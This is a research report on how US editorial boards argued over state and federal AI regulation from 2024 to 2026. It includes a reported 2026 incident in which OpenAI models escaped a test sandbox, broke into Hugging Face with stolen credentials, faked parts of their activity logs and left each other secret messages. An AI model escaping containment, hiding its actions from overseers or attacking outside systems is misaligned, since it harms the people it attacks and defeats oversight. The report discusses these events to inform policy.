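The editorial's examples were weaker than its argument. The one Washington measure it described set up a task force to study AI, which a ban on regulation would hardly affect. The editorial also quoted Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, on the need to protect blue-collar workers, and raised the effect of data centers on energy costs. These concerns are reasons to worry about AI policy in general, but they do little to show that states should write it.

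The two boards may disagree less than their headlines suggest. The Washington editorial does not oppose a single federal rule book, though the board clearly thought states should not wait for one. Bloomberg's board supported preemption with a federal standard, but it is unclear whether it would have accepted preemption without one.

### What the executive order could do

Trump had an executive order ready as an alternative while Congress was considering the defense bill. An early draft leaked on 20 November, the same day Republicans began their attempt, and the White House then seems to have paused it, according to the law firm DLA Piper's client note *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the order on 11 December, after the attempt had failed. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), opens by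 linking American leadership in AI to national and economic security.

The Constitution gives the president no power to preempt state AI rules by executive order, and Congress has not delegated any, as the Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explained. But the president can instruct federal officials, and Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome" and the Commerce Department to list problematic ones, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). He also threatened to restrict broadband money and other grants to states with AI laws.

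Both methods have limits. To win a lawsuit, the task force must persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. Whether an agency can withhold a grant depends on how much discretion Congress gave it. A state law stays in force until a court blocks it. The law firm Gibson Dunn therefore predicted in *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) that the order would have a limited practical effect, and it advised companies to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws.

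The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. These exemptions resemble those in the failed Blackburn-Cruz compromise and do not obviously cover laws on catastrophic risk. SB 53, which was three weeks from taking effect, was therefore more exposed than many of the deepfake laws that boards had defended in the summer.

*CalMatters* reported that California had the most to lose because it had passed about a dozen AI laws in 2025, more than any other state. The next four states were Texas, Montana, Utah and Arkansas, all with Republican legislatures, so the threat to withhold money from states with AI laws also applied to some of Trump's own supporters.

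### The *Denver Gazette* backs the order

The only editorial found on the signed order, the Denver Gazette's *A presidential reprieve from Colorado’s bungled AI law*, supported it. The editorial appeared the week after the signing. Colorado had passed a law in 2024 against "algorithmic discrimination," or unfair treatment by automated systems, for example in hiring. Legislators had already delayed the law until June 2026. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had signed the law with regrets and had said that Congress should regulate AI, so the board argued that Trump had given him the way out of the law that he wanted.

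The board began by describing the order as "blocking states from mandating their own regulations," which is more than an executive order can do. A reader who stopped after the second paragraph would have thought Colorado's law was already void. The board later described the task force, the list and the grants accurately, and acknowledged that Colorado might not comply.

The board objected mainly to Colorado's law itself. It thought the standards were unattainable, expected developers to leave for less demanding states, and cited an analysis by Colorado's Common Sense Institute, which found that the law "could impose severe economic costs." If that is right, Colorado should repeal the law, which its legislature could do without federal help. To justify federal action against other states, the board would have needed to show that their laws were bad too. The editorial doesn't discuss any of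 those laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

The board's general principle was that federal meddling is justified when it restrains state meddling that could smother an important technology. But someone who thinks a state law is sensible won't accept that it would smother the technology, so the principle cannot settle whether the federal government should override that law.

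The *Gazette* agreed with both of the earlier editorials that the rules should ideally come from Congress. It wanted light regulation that was the same in all 50 states. But it also wanted Colorado to put its law on hold before any such framework existed. The *Gazette* therefore supported preemption with a federal standard as the eventual goal, but was content for Colorado to have neither a state nor a federal law of this kind until then.

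### Signed articles and missing editorials

Individuals wrote most of the opinion pieces found on the order. The Week's commentary digest, *Trump vs. states*, quoted a *New York Post* piece in which Michael Solon defended the order's aim but called the order itself a "jerry-rigged solution at best," arguing that regulating interstate commerce is Congress's job. Because this is an op-ed, the position of the *Post*'s board remains unknown.

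Solon also wrote that California requires all AI models to be "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" or face a $1 million fine. This misreads SB 53, which uses those words to describe the purpose of CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The fine applies instead to large frontier developers that break the law's rules on safety plans and incident reports.

Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee attacked the order a week or two after Bloomberg's editorial board called for a single federal rule book. Lee argued that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and other wealthy investors were counting on "paralysis at the federal level" to avoid any regulation. The two positions are compatible, because someone can want a federal rule book and still doubt that this president will produce one.

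In *The Atlantic*, former defense secretary Chuck Hagel argued that state laws against deepfaked officials and AI-driven phishing protect the country from China, because a foreign government would exploit the weaknesses these laws address. He was responding to supporters of the order, who said that state laws would hold America back against China. Hagel thought that replacing such laws with federal oversight that did not yet exist would be a disaster. His argument is good for deepfakes and fraud, but it leaves open whether Congress could do the same job better.

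This report found no editorial on the order or the 2026 federal bills in *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times*, the Albany *Times Union* or *The Mercury News*, but it relied on only one or two searches for each paper. The searches did not cover the other California and New York papers by name, including the *Los Angeles Times*. Its board had defended SB 1047 as a backstop, so it had a clear reason to comment when the White House tried to remove state laws before Congress had set a standard.

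### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

The *Gazette* got part of what it wanted within months. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in federal court to block the law. The Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court fully blocked enforcement three days later. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, counted this as the task force's first win.

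The win was easy because the state had already agreed to stop, so it doesn't show how a judge would have ruled after hearing a full defense of the law.

In June, however, the Associated Press reported no indication that the White House had carried out its threat to go to court against a state's AI law or withhold money. That fits Jung's account only if joining a company's lawsuit doesn't count as going to court. The distinction is thin, and Jung's account is the better guide to what happened in Colorado. The AP's report that there was no sign of money being withheld has not been challenged.

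The *Gazette* had urged Colorado's legislators to scrap the law and leave the subject to Congress. They scrapped it but passed a narrower one in its place. According to the Associated Press, the state adopted new requirements in May for companies that use AI systems in important areas such as employment.

The case also has little bearing on the frontier laws. Colorado's original law restricted what companies' systems could do to people, whereas SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, so a judge who objected to Colorado's law might still accept SB 53.

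Other states kept pursuing AI legislation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with members from industry and academia, told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. Illinois's frontier bill passed almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, described the state as "pretty independent" when a reporter asked her about Trump's threat.

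### The federal bills of 2026

Because the order could not displace state laws, the White House also asked Congress to do so. In its framework of 20 March 2026, the White House called for "a minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant ones," as quoted in an op-ed on the syndication site ArcaMax. The Associated Press reported that the White House also used the framework to urge Congress to protect children, intellectual property and free speech.

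This appears to pair preemption with a federal standard, but the subjects in the AP's summary do not include catastrophic risk. If Congress overrode SB 53 and passed new rules only on children, copyright and speech, frontier developers would lose their state obligations and gain no federal ones on safety. For them, the law would have much the same effect as the moratorium, but without the ten-year limit. A board's support for "a national standard" is therefore unclear unless the board explains what the standard should cover.

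On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more substantial proposal, the Great American AI Act. The 269-page discussion draft was meant to collect comments before they formally introduced a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). It would have preempted state AI laws for three years and written several existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

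The draft differed from the 2025 moratorium in length and in what it offered in return. In July the House received a stand-alone bipartisan bill, drawn from the draft, that proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Those are the main duties in the Illinois law. If a federal law imposed them nationally, companies would have one set of rules and the public would keep much of the protection the states had created. The three-year limit would also give Congress a reason to return to the subject, or let states legislate again if it didn't.

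The draft nonetheless met what the Associated Press called "withering criticism" from key members of both parties. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg agreed that the clause was narrower than earlier ones but objected to having it at all, arguing that many independent regulators working at once will notice problems that a single one would miss.

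Weinberg's alternative was a federal floor, a minimum national rule that states such as California or Illinois could exceed. Congress would deal with the risks it is best placed to handle, including threats to human survival and national security. A floor removes the worry that a weak federal law would override stronger state ones, but companies would still lack a single set of rules because they would have to check what each state had added.

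The searches found no editorial on the draft or the July bill. This is the most regrettable gap in the record on preemption, because the draft would have made boards choose whether to accept a temporary override of state laws tied to federal safety duties. The Pittsburgh board had opposed "completely" neutering the states, and Bloomberg's had wanted one set of rules. The draft might have satisfied both boards or neither.

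### The alarm of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, badly designed experiments by AI companies led to cyberattacks on businesses such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and on government websites in the United States and Australia. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stressed that the models involved had not been released to the public. They concluded that the law should cover research and testing as well as the release of models.

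These incidents gave boards a reason to reconsider their earlier editorials. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 had dismissed the dangers it addressed as hypothetical. A breached website is far less serious than mass casualties, but the incidents made it hard to argue that developers always kept their most advanced systems under control.

After a series of grim warnings from industry leaders in September, the House leaders disagreed about how to respond, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted Congress to act immediately. Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could slow down by themselves if they wished, and rejected "a moratorium on the development of AI." The moratorium Johnson rejected would have restrained AI companies, while the one his party proposed in 2025 would have restrained the states. An editorial "against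 a moratorium" from the autumn of these warnings could therefore be about either.

On 24 September a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026) reported 26 attorneys general, while ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reported 23 states in what appears to be the same appeal. Ten months earlier, 36 attorneys general had asked Congress not to stop states from regulating AI, a position compatible with wanting a strong federal law.

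The editorial board of the Charleston City Paper, a South Carolina weekly, made a similar demand in *Congress must step up to regulate AI* (17 September 2026), which compared AI to high-fructose corn syrup and Red Dye No. 3. The comparison puts AI among products that people consume widely before anyone has dealt with their risks. The dye example also happens to favor state action, since California banned Red Dye No. 3 from food in 2023 and federal regulators followed in 2025.

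The headline calls for federal regulation but not for preemption. The searches found no earlier *City Paper* editorial on AI, so the board may have been responding to the alarm or may have held this view for years.

The Vindicator, an Ohio paper, published a more skeptical article the same month, *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026). It ran in the editorials section but may be a signed column. It began with regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the officials who are supposed to regulate them. Its first example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. That history is a reason to be wary of a single rule book, because companies would need to capture only one regulator. But someone with that concern could still want Congress to act, perhaps with better safeguards, so the opening does not establish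 the paper's position.

Searches found no editorial board that wrote about preemption both before and after the summer of 2026, so it is unclear whether Bloomberg, the *Denver Gazette* or the Washington State board changed their views. *Newsday* published a call for restraint on 6 December, *AI race needs human judgment and restraint* (Dobie, 2026), but it was a column rather than a board editorial.

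Congress did not resolve the matter before the midterm elections. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). News From The States reported in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that by late September only one of them, a fairly weak measure on electricity costs, had a plausible chance of passing before the vote.

The new Congress may be more willing to act. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, found that its members favored heavy regulation but would need to get any bill past a president who prefers light regulation. Londono saw this as an opening for modest rules. The privacy group EPIC, which had contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, still maintained that no president or agency could erase state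 AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress could displace those laws, and if it did so with a modest federal law, editorial boards would have to decide how weak a national standard they would accept.

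## Do the arguments the boards relied on hold up?

Some of the boards' arguments have held up better than others since 2025. The prediction that Congress would not act has been right so far, while the objection that AI's dangers were hypothetical is now much weaker. Bloomberg's board complained about conflicting state laws, which was mostly wrong about frontier AI at the time but may become more accurate in 2027.

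### If Congress does not act

The *Los Angeles Times*, *The Seattle Times* and the Washington State board all argued that states had to step in because Congress would not. Their prediction about Congress has held up for more than two years. When Newsom ordered new work on AI safety in September 2026, he wrote in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) that federal action was not forthcoming, and he blamed the president and congressional leaders.

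The best reply is that the executive branch has acted even though Congress has not. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House briefly considered government review of the most capable models before release. In June it settled for a voluntary framework through which companies can offer early access. A federal testing center also has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. If the government has deliberately chosen voluntary testing over binding rules, a state that imposes such rules is overriding national policy rather than filling a gap. But Congress never made that choice. The closest it came to a decision was the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025, which left the states free to legislate.

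Even if states should act, their laws may not work, and SB 53 did badly in its first big test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 10 August a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

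That exclusion may be narrower than KQED suggests. SB 53 also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, except in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and the research nonprofit METR found that the models had faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exception did not apply, but would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

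Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's text makes this plausible. Developers would have had to report when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. OpenAI could have replied that stealing test answers did not raise that risk.

SB 53 was therefore a poor backstop in this case, but it gave California a law to amend. In his order, Newsom asked for advice within two months on adding loss-of-control incidents to the reporting rules, and his advisers recommended expanding the rules. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI that same summer and got little. The boards were right that waiting for Congress would leave a gap, but none of them spent much time on whether the state laws were good enough to fill it.

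### The burden of fifty sets of rules

Bloomberg's board and the *Denver Gazette* objected to letting every state write its own AI rules, and the Washington State board conceded that this would be inefficient. OpenAI (2025) had made the same complaint in an August letter to Newsom, warning that a patchwork of laws drawn from some of the 1,000 bills then in state legislatures could slow innovation without improving safety.

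Very few of those bills concerned frontier models. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), counted three states considering bills on the risks of the most advanced models in September 2025. With one main bill in each state, that is about 0.3% of OpenAI's thousand. No newer count was found, but the number has stayed small. CSIS compared six such bills from five states, from SB 1047 to June 2026, two of which were still pending.

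The laws that states passed were also mostly narrow. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws enacted by 41 states in 2024. Twenty-two states barred AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Sixteen states set up bodies to study AI, which pose little threat to frontier developers.

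Differing laws can burden a company by contradicting each other, so that obeying one means breaking another, or by each adding separate requirements. In June 2025, before any frontier law existed, O'Donoghue knew of no contradiction. Colorado and Utah, for example, required different disclosures, so a company needed two compliance processes but could follow both laws. As of early December 2026, SB 53 is the only frontier law in force, so no company is yet subject to two that could conflict. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

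The three states' requirements also seem unlikely to conflict in January, because a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest rule on each point. A company that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour limit also meets California's 15-day deadline, and California's SB 53 doesn't forbid the audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

New York's decision to copy California weakens the complaint further. Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded that developers were not facing the large extra burden that supporters of preemption had predicted. The two laws still differ in some ways. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that New York's law, unlike California's, applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state.

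This convergence may not last. New York's new AI office can add transparency requirements by regulation, without another legislative vote. In California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out Newsom's November 2026 plan for safety standards and outside testing. If legislators adopt these measures, companies will have substantial duties in California that New York does not impose, and Bloomberg's board would have a better case than it had in December 2025.

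Its case for federal rules was always strongest for frontier models, because developers sell much the same product in every state. Bullock points out that regulating a new technology too early can lock in bad rules, but he found that state AI laws in effect in late 2025 placed no significant burden on developers.

But the history of preemption offers little support for the 2025 moratorium. Congress has typically replaced the state laws it overrode with a federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a Supreme Court holding that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless a federal scheme also regulates the private parties in it. Bullock notes that Congress has sometimes overridden state laws to deregulate, as it did for airlines in 1978. But that law covered only rates, routes and services, so states could still regulate airport zoning and decide who paid for damaged luggage.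 The moratorium would have covered nearly all AI-specific regulation. Legislators also had decades of experience with air travel by 1978, while the moratorium was proposed less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

A single federal rule book might not be less burdensome, either. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, two national regulators that critics blame for slowing innovation. A company that dislikes one state's rules can at least try to persuade another state to write better ones, but if a federal agency must approve its product, it has no other regulator to turn to.

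### Harms that had not happened

The Southern California News Group's board may have thought catastrophic risks were imaginary, but the only evidence for this is one clause by a columnist. The *Los Angeles Times* board argued for acting before such harm occurred. Opponents of SB 1047 were right that, as of 2024, nobody had caused mass casualties with an AI model. They could also reasonably worry that legislators with no incidents to study would regulate the wrong thing.

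A harm can be hypothetical because it has not happened yet or because it probably never will. The incidents of 2026 bear mostly on the second claim. KQED's account of the Hugging Face attack, based largely on OpenAI's own, shows how far the models went without instructions. OpenAI was testing how well they could hack and had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

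Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later disclosed further incidents in which their agents acted without authorization.

The situation was arguably artificial, because OpenAI had removed the safeguards and told the models to hack, but it had not told them to attack another company. Developers also have to test their newest models, often with safeguards off, to find out what they can do. If containment fails during these tests, some of the danger comes before the public can use the model.

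The damage was still far below what either California bill defined as catastrophic. The attack is good evidence that developers can lose control of their models and that these models can carry out serious cyberattacks. It provides little evidence about biological weapons, the example supporters of the bills used most. Newsom's order mentions "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons" but gives no details, so it is unclear how close anyone came to succeeding.

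*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes once-hypothetical risks as "serious, documented concerns." One of its thirteen authors, Cuéllar, has an interest in the debate, since he co-led the working group whose recommendations SB 53 follows and now works at Anthropic. But the report's examples, such as models exploiting unknown software flaws and entering outside databases without permission, match what the companies themselves disclosed.

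No one knows how often such incidents happen. When KQED wrote about the attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. The other developers may have had none, or may have kept quiet, since no law required them to tell the public. Anyone who calls the risk negligible is relying on voluntary disclosures.

Eight members of Congress had called the dangers that SB 1047 addressed hypothetical. After the attack, two of them told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill. One of the two, Ro Khanna, now argued that the federal government was the better regulator and wanted a federal institute with power over how companies train models. He could believe that however serious the risks were, so his opposition to a state law no longer depended on the risks being hypothetical.

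### Start-ups and open models

The *Los Angeles Times* board reported the objection that SB 1047 would discourage companies from sharing models, and the *Denver Gazette* expected developers to leave Colorado over the state's AI law. We found no editorial that opposed a frontier bill mainly because it would harm start-ups or open models, but op-ed writers and lobbyists often made that argument.

Two days before the veto, the Brookings Institution, a think tank, published *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which examined four disputed claims about SB 1047. According to it, the most widespread claim was that the bill directly covered start-ups, small businesses and academics. The bill's cost thresholds exempted nearly all of them, but Andreessen Horowitz had claimed that the bill applied to modified models whatever they cost.

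A second claim was that developers would have to guarantee that no use of a model could cause catastrophe. The version critics attacked required "reasonable assurance," which it explicitly distinguished from certainty. A third claim was that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted this claim because an earlier version required companies to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. Legislators still replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, and the perjury penalty with ordinary civil liability. Brookings thinks the false claims probably helped bring about the first change.

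The fourth claim, about open models, was better founded. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, said that the required "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI because developers cannot shut down models that other people have downloaded. Legislators had tried to fix this in June 2024 by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled, but one clause still seemed to cover every large model. Brookings therefore hesitates to call Li's claim a misrepresentation. The final amendments removed the ambiguity.

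Even the final version of SB 1047 could have discouraged companies from releasing open models, because a jury might have found that a developer failed to take reasonable care by releasing a dangerous model that anyone could modify. Brookings cites evidence that a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The bill's defenders could reply that it would have changed little for developers because negligence law already requires reasonable care, but then it would also have added less protection than its supporters hoped.

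The best version of the start-up objection is that SB 1047 could have hurt small companies indirectly. A small company that built its product on a free model from Meta would have been exempt from the bill, but it would have suffered if the bill had led Meta to stop releasing such models. That is much less likely under SB 53, which lets a company release what it likes as long as it publishes its safety plan and follows it.

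SB 53's thresholds also exempt almost all AI developers. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the law's computing threshold.

Critics who thought these thresholds missed some dangers had a better point. The thresholds protect start-ups, but this gap is one of the law's weaknesses. The Carnegie Endowment described the critics' worry that a fixed computing threshold would eventually catch routine development while missing smaller models trained more efficiently. California's legislators partly agreed. Their findings for SB 53 acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

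There is no sign yet that the AI industry is leaving California. According to Newsom's September order, issued almost nine months after SB 53 took effect, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state. Newsom was defending his own law, and the figure can't show how many companies would be there without it. But it doesn't support opponents' forecast of an exodus.

### Rules for uses or rules for models

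Newsom objected to SB 1047 because it regulated models regardless of how people used them. The *Financial Times* board may have agreed, and the Southern California News Group saw some merit in narrower laws on particular harms. Regulating uses makes sense for hiring software, and it also covers small models that a computing threshold misses.

The Hugging Face attack is a problem for this view because OpenAI was testing the models internally, and one was unreleased. A law that applied only when someone deployed AI in hiring, medicine or a power grid would not have covered them.

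Supporters could answer that the law should punish bad results, whoever or whatever causes them, and that hacking is already illegal. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that the attack would probably violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a foreign state had carried it out. But that law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI apparently did not mean its models to attack anyone. Hugging Face might still sue for negligence, but a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the victim has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

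The enacted laws partly cover this stage. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require safety frameworks to cover models that companies use only internally. But California's incident reports leave a gap. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to close part of it by requiring companies to monitor models in training and testing for serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law.

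Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest dividing responsibility, with states regulating many uses of AI and the federal government regulating the development of models. On that view, Newsom was right about hiring software, but his objection was a poor reason to reject a law on how companies build and test frontier models.

### Whether state laws move Congress

The *Los Angeles Times* board hoped that SB 1047 would push the federal government to set national standards. American car regulation is the best precedent for a state law doing this. In the early 1960s California set the country's first limits on vehicle emissions, and car makers argued that California was a special case. They called for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965 and overrode most state rules two years later, but let California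 seek permission to keep stricter ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry could accept two standards but not more.

In a similar case in the late 1980s, food manufacturers facing a wave of state labeling bills asked Congress to override them. Congress wrote strict national rules that states could enforce but not change. That arrangement would suit frontier AI fairly well, since companies would have one set of rules and state attorneys general could still sue them.

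Vermont's 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food is a less encouraging precedent for the *Times* board. It pushed Congress to act, but less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that replaced it with a far weaker federal standard.

These cases suggest that states put pressure on Congress when their laws disagree. By copying California, New York made compliance easier for AI companies, which gave them less reason to ask for a federal law. A board cannot expect state laws to be similar enough to answer the complaint about a patchwork and also different enough to make the industry call for national rules.

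So far, state laws have given Congress a model for legislation more than they have pressured it to act. CSIS found that legislators were drawing on the core elements of the state bills for a possible federal one, and the House bill of July 2026 proposed audits and transparency reports. But Congress has passed neither that bill nor any other comprehensive AI law. The state bills also helped provoke the moratorium of 2025, which offered no standard. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that a leaked draft of Trump's executive order named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law. The final order did not, perhaps because companies had decided the law was acceptable.

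If Congress acts in 2027, it will be hard to say how much credit the states deserve, because accidents have also often led to federal regulation. Fatal collisions between military and civilian planes, for example, led Congress to create a national aviation agency in 1958. OpenAI asked California for stricter rules only after its own models had attacked another company.

### Whistleblowers, audits and enforcement

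The editorials collected for this report rarely or never discuss how the state would know whether a company was following the law. The *Los Angeles Times* board listed whistleblower protections among SB 1047's provisions, but none of the collected editorials examined those protections or weighed the audits or penalties in the laws that passed.

This matters most for SB 53, because the law has no systematic way to check that companies keep their promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argued that enforcement would depend on news reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's judgment that the law "does a little, not enough." At the hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said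 it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Her remark isn't evidence that companies were breaking the law, but if the legislator in charge of overseeing it couldn't tell after seven months, the public probably couldn't either.

Whistleblowers are therefore the law's main source of inside information. A company may not retaliate against protected employees, who can sue if it does. Once they make an initial showing, the company has to prove its case, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualified and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. New York's law adds no protections, probably because the state's existing laws may already apply.

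Reporters will have trouble filling the gap, because the bill exempts incident reports, companies' assessments of the risks from using their own models, and whistleblower reports from California's public records law, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed incident report could show others how to repeat the attack. But editorial boards often defend access to public records, and none of the editorials found mentioned these exemptions.

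Legislators considered requiring audits and then dropped the idea. In July 2025 they added a yearly outside audit to SB 53 but delayed when it would take effect. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the delay would give the young auditing industry time to grow. Under the final text, companies only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The RAISE Act lost a similar audit requirement after fierce opposition, according to CSIS.

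The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a company can limit what outsiders examine when access is voluntary. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine what had happened, but only from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that the researchers agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their findings still included the secret messages and faked logs. An auditor with a legal right to the records would not have needed OpenAI's permission to ask about the activity in May.

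The two auditing laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 don't create that right. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that neither law requires an AI company to undergo an audit. In his order, Newsom went further and asked whether large developers should have to host approved auditors in their labs.

Only the attorney general can bring a case under most of SB 53, and the maximum fine is small for a large company. State agencies may also struggle to use what companies send them. Phillips-Robins and Singer found that neither California's law nor New York's provides a framework for analyzing incident reports or companies' reports on their internal models.

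Stronger rules will take time. Moses notes that a new California law usually takes effect the January after it passes, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent or the state uses a faster route, such as the budget or emergency powers. An audit requirement passed in 2027 would normally begin in January 2028, the same month as Illinois's.

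## How closely did the editorials follow industry and advocate messaging?

The *Los Angeles Times* editorial on SB 1047 closely resembles the case the bill's supporters were making that month. Bloomberg's editorial on state AI laws opens much as supporters of a national standard opened their arguments, while *The Seattle Times* relied on state officials rather than on companies or safety groups. None of this proves that a campaign shaped an editorial. The only documented contact between a board and a company is the Seattle board's interview with Microsoft's president, and the board did not adopt Microsoft's position. There is even less evidence that the editorials influenced lawmakers.

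### The campaign over SB 1047

By the time the *Los Angeles Times* endorsed the bill on 22 August 2024, opponents had settled on a few arguments, including that the dangers it addressed were hypothetical. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made this argument to Wiener in a 7 August letter posted by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that the bill neglected "demonstrable" risks such as misinformation and discrimination. Eight days later, she and seven other California Democrats sent Newsom a nearly identical sentence, which appears in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

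OpenAI (2024) focused on who should write the rules. It told Wiener on 21 August that frontier models raised national security questions for the federal government, and that federal policy would serve innovation better than "a patchwork of state laws." It saw a role for states on narrower issues, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote mainly about start-ups. In a letter of 2 August, it argued that the computing power used to train models was growing about fourfold a year, so the bill's thresholds would soon cover small companies. It also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce, and that executives could not sensibly make sworn statements, under penalty of perjury, about risks that nobody knew how to measure. Wiener dropped the perjury penalty two weeks later.

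Most of the trade associations sent their letters too late for those letters to have influenced the editorial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and has the same date as the editorial. NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups called the harms "entirely theoretical" in a joint letter, dated 27 August according to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. Three days later SIIA (2024), a software trade association, warned Newsom that the bill would weaken national security.

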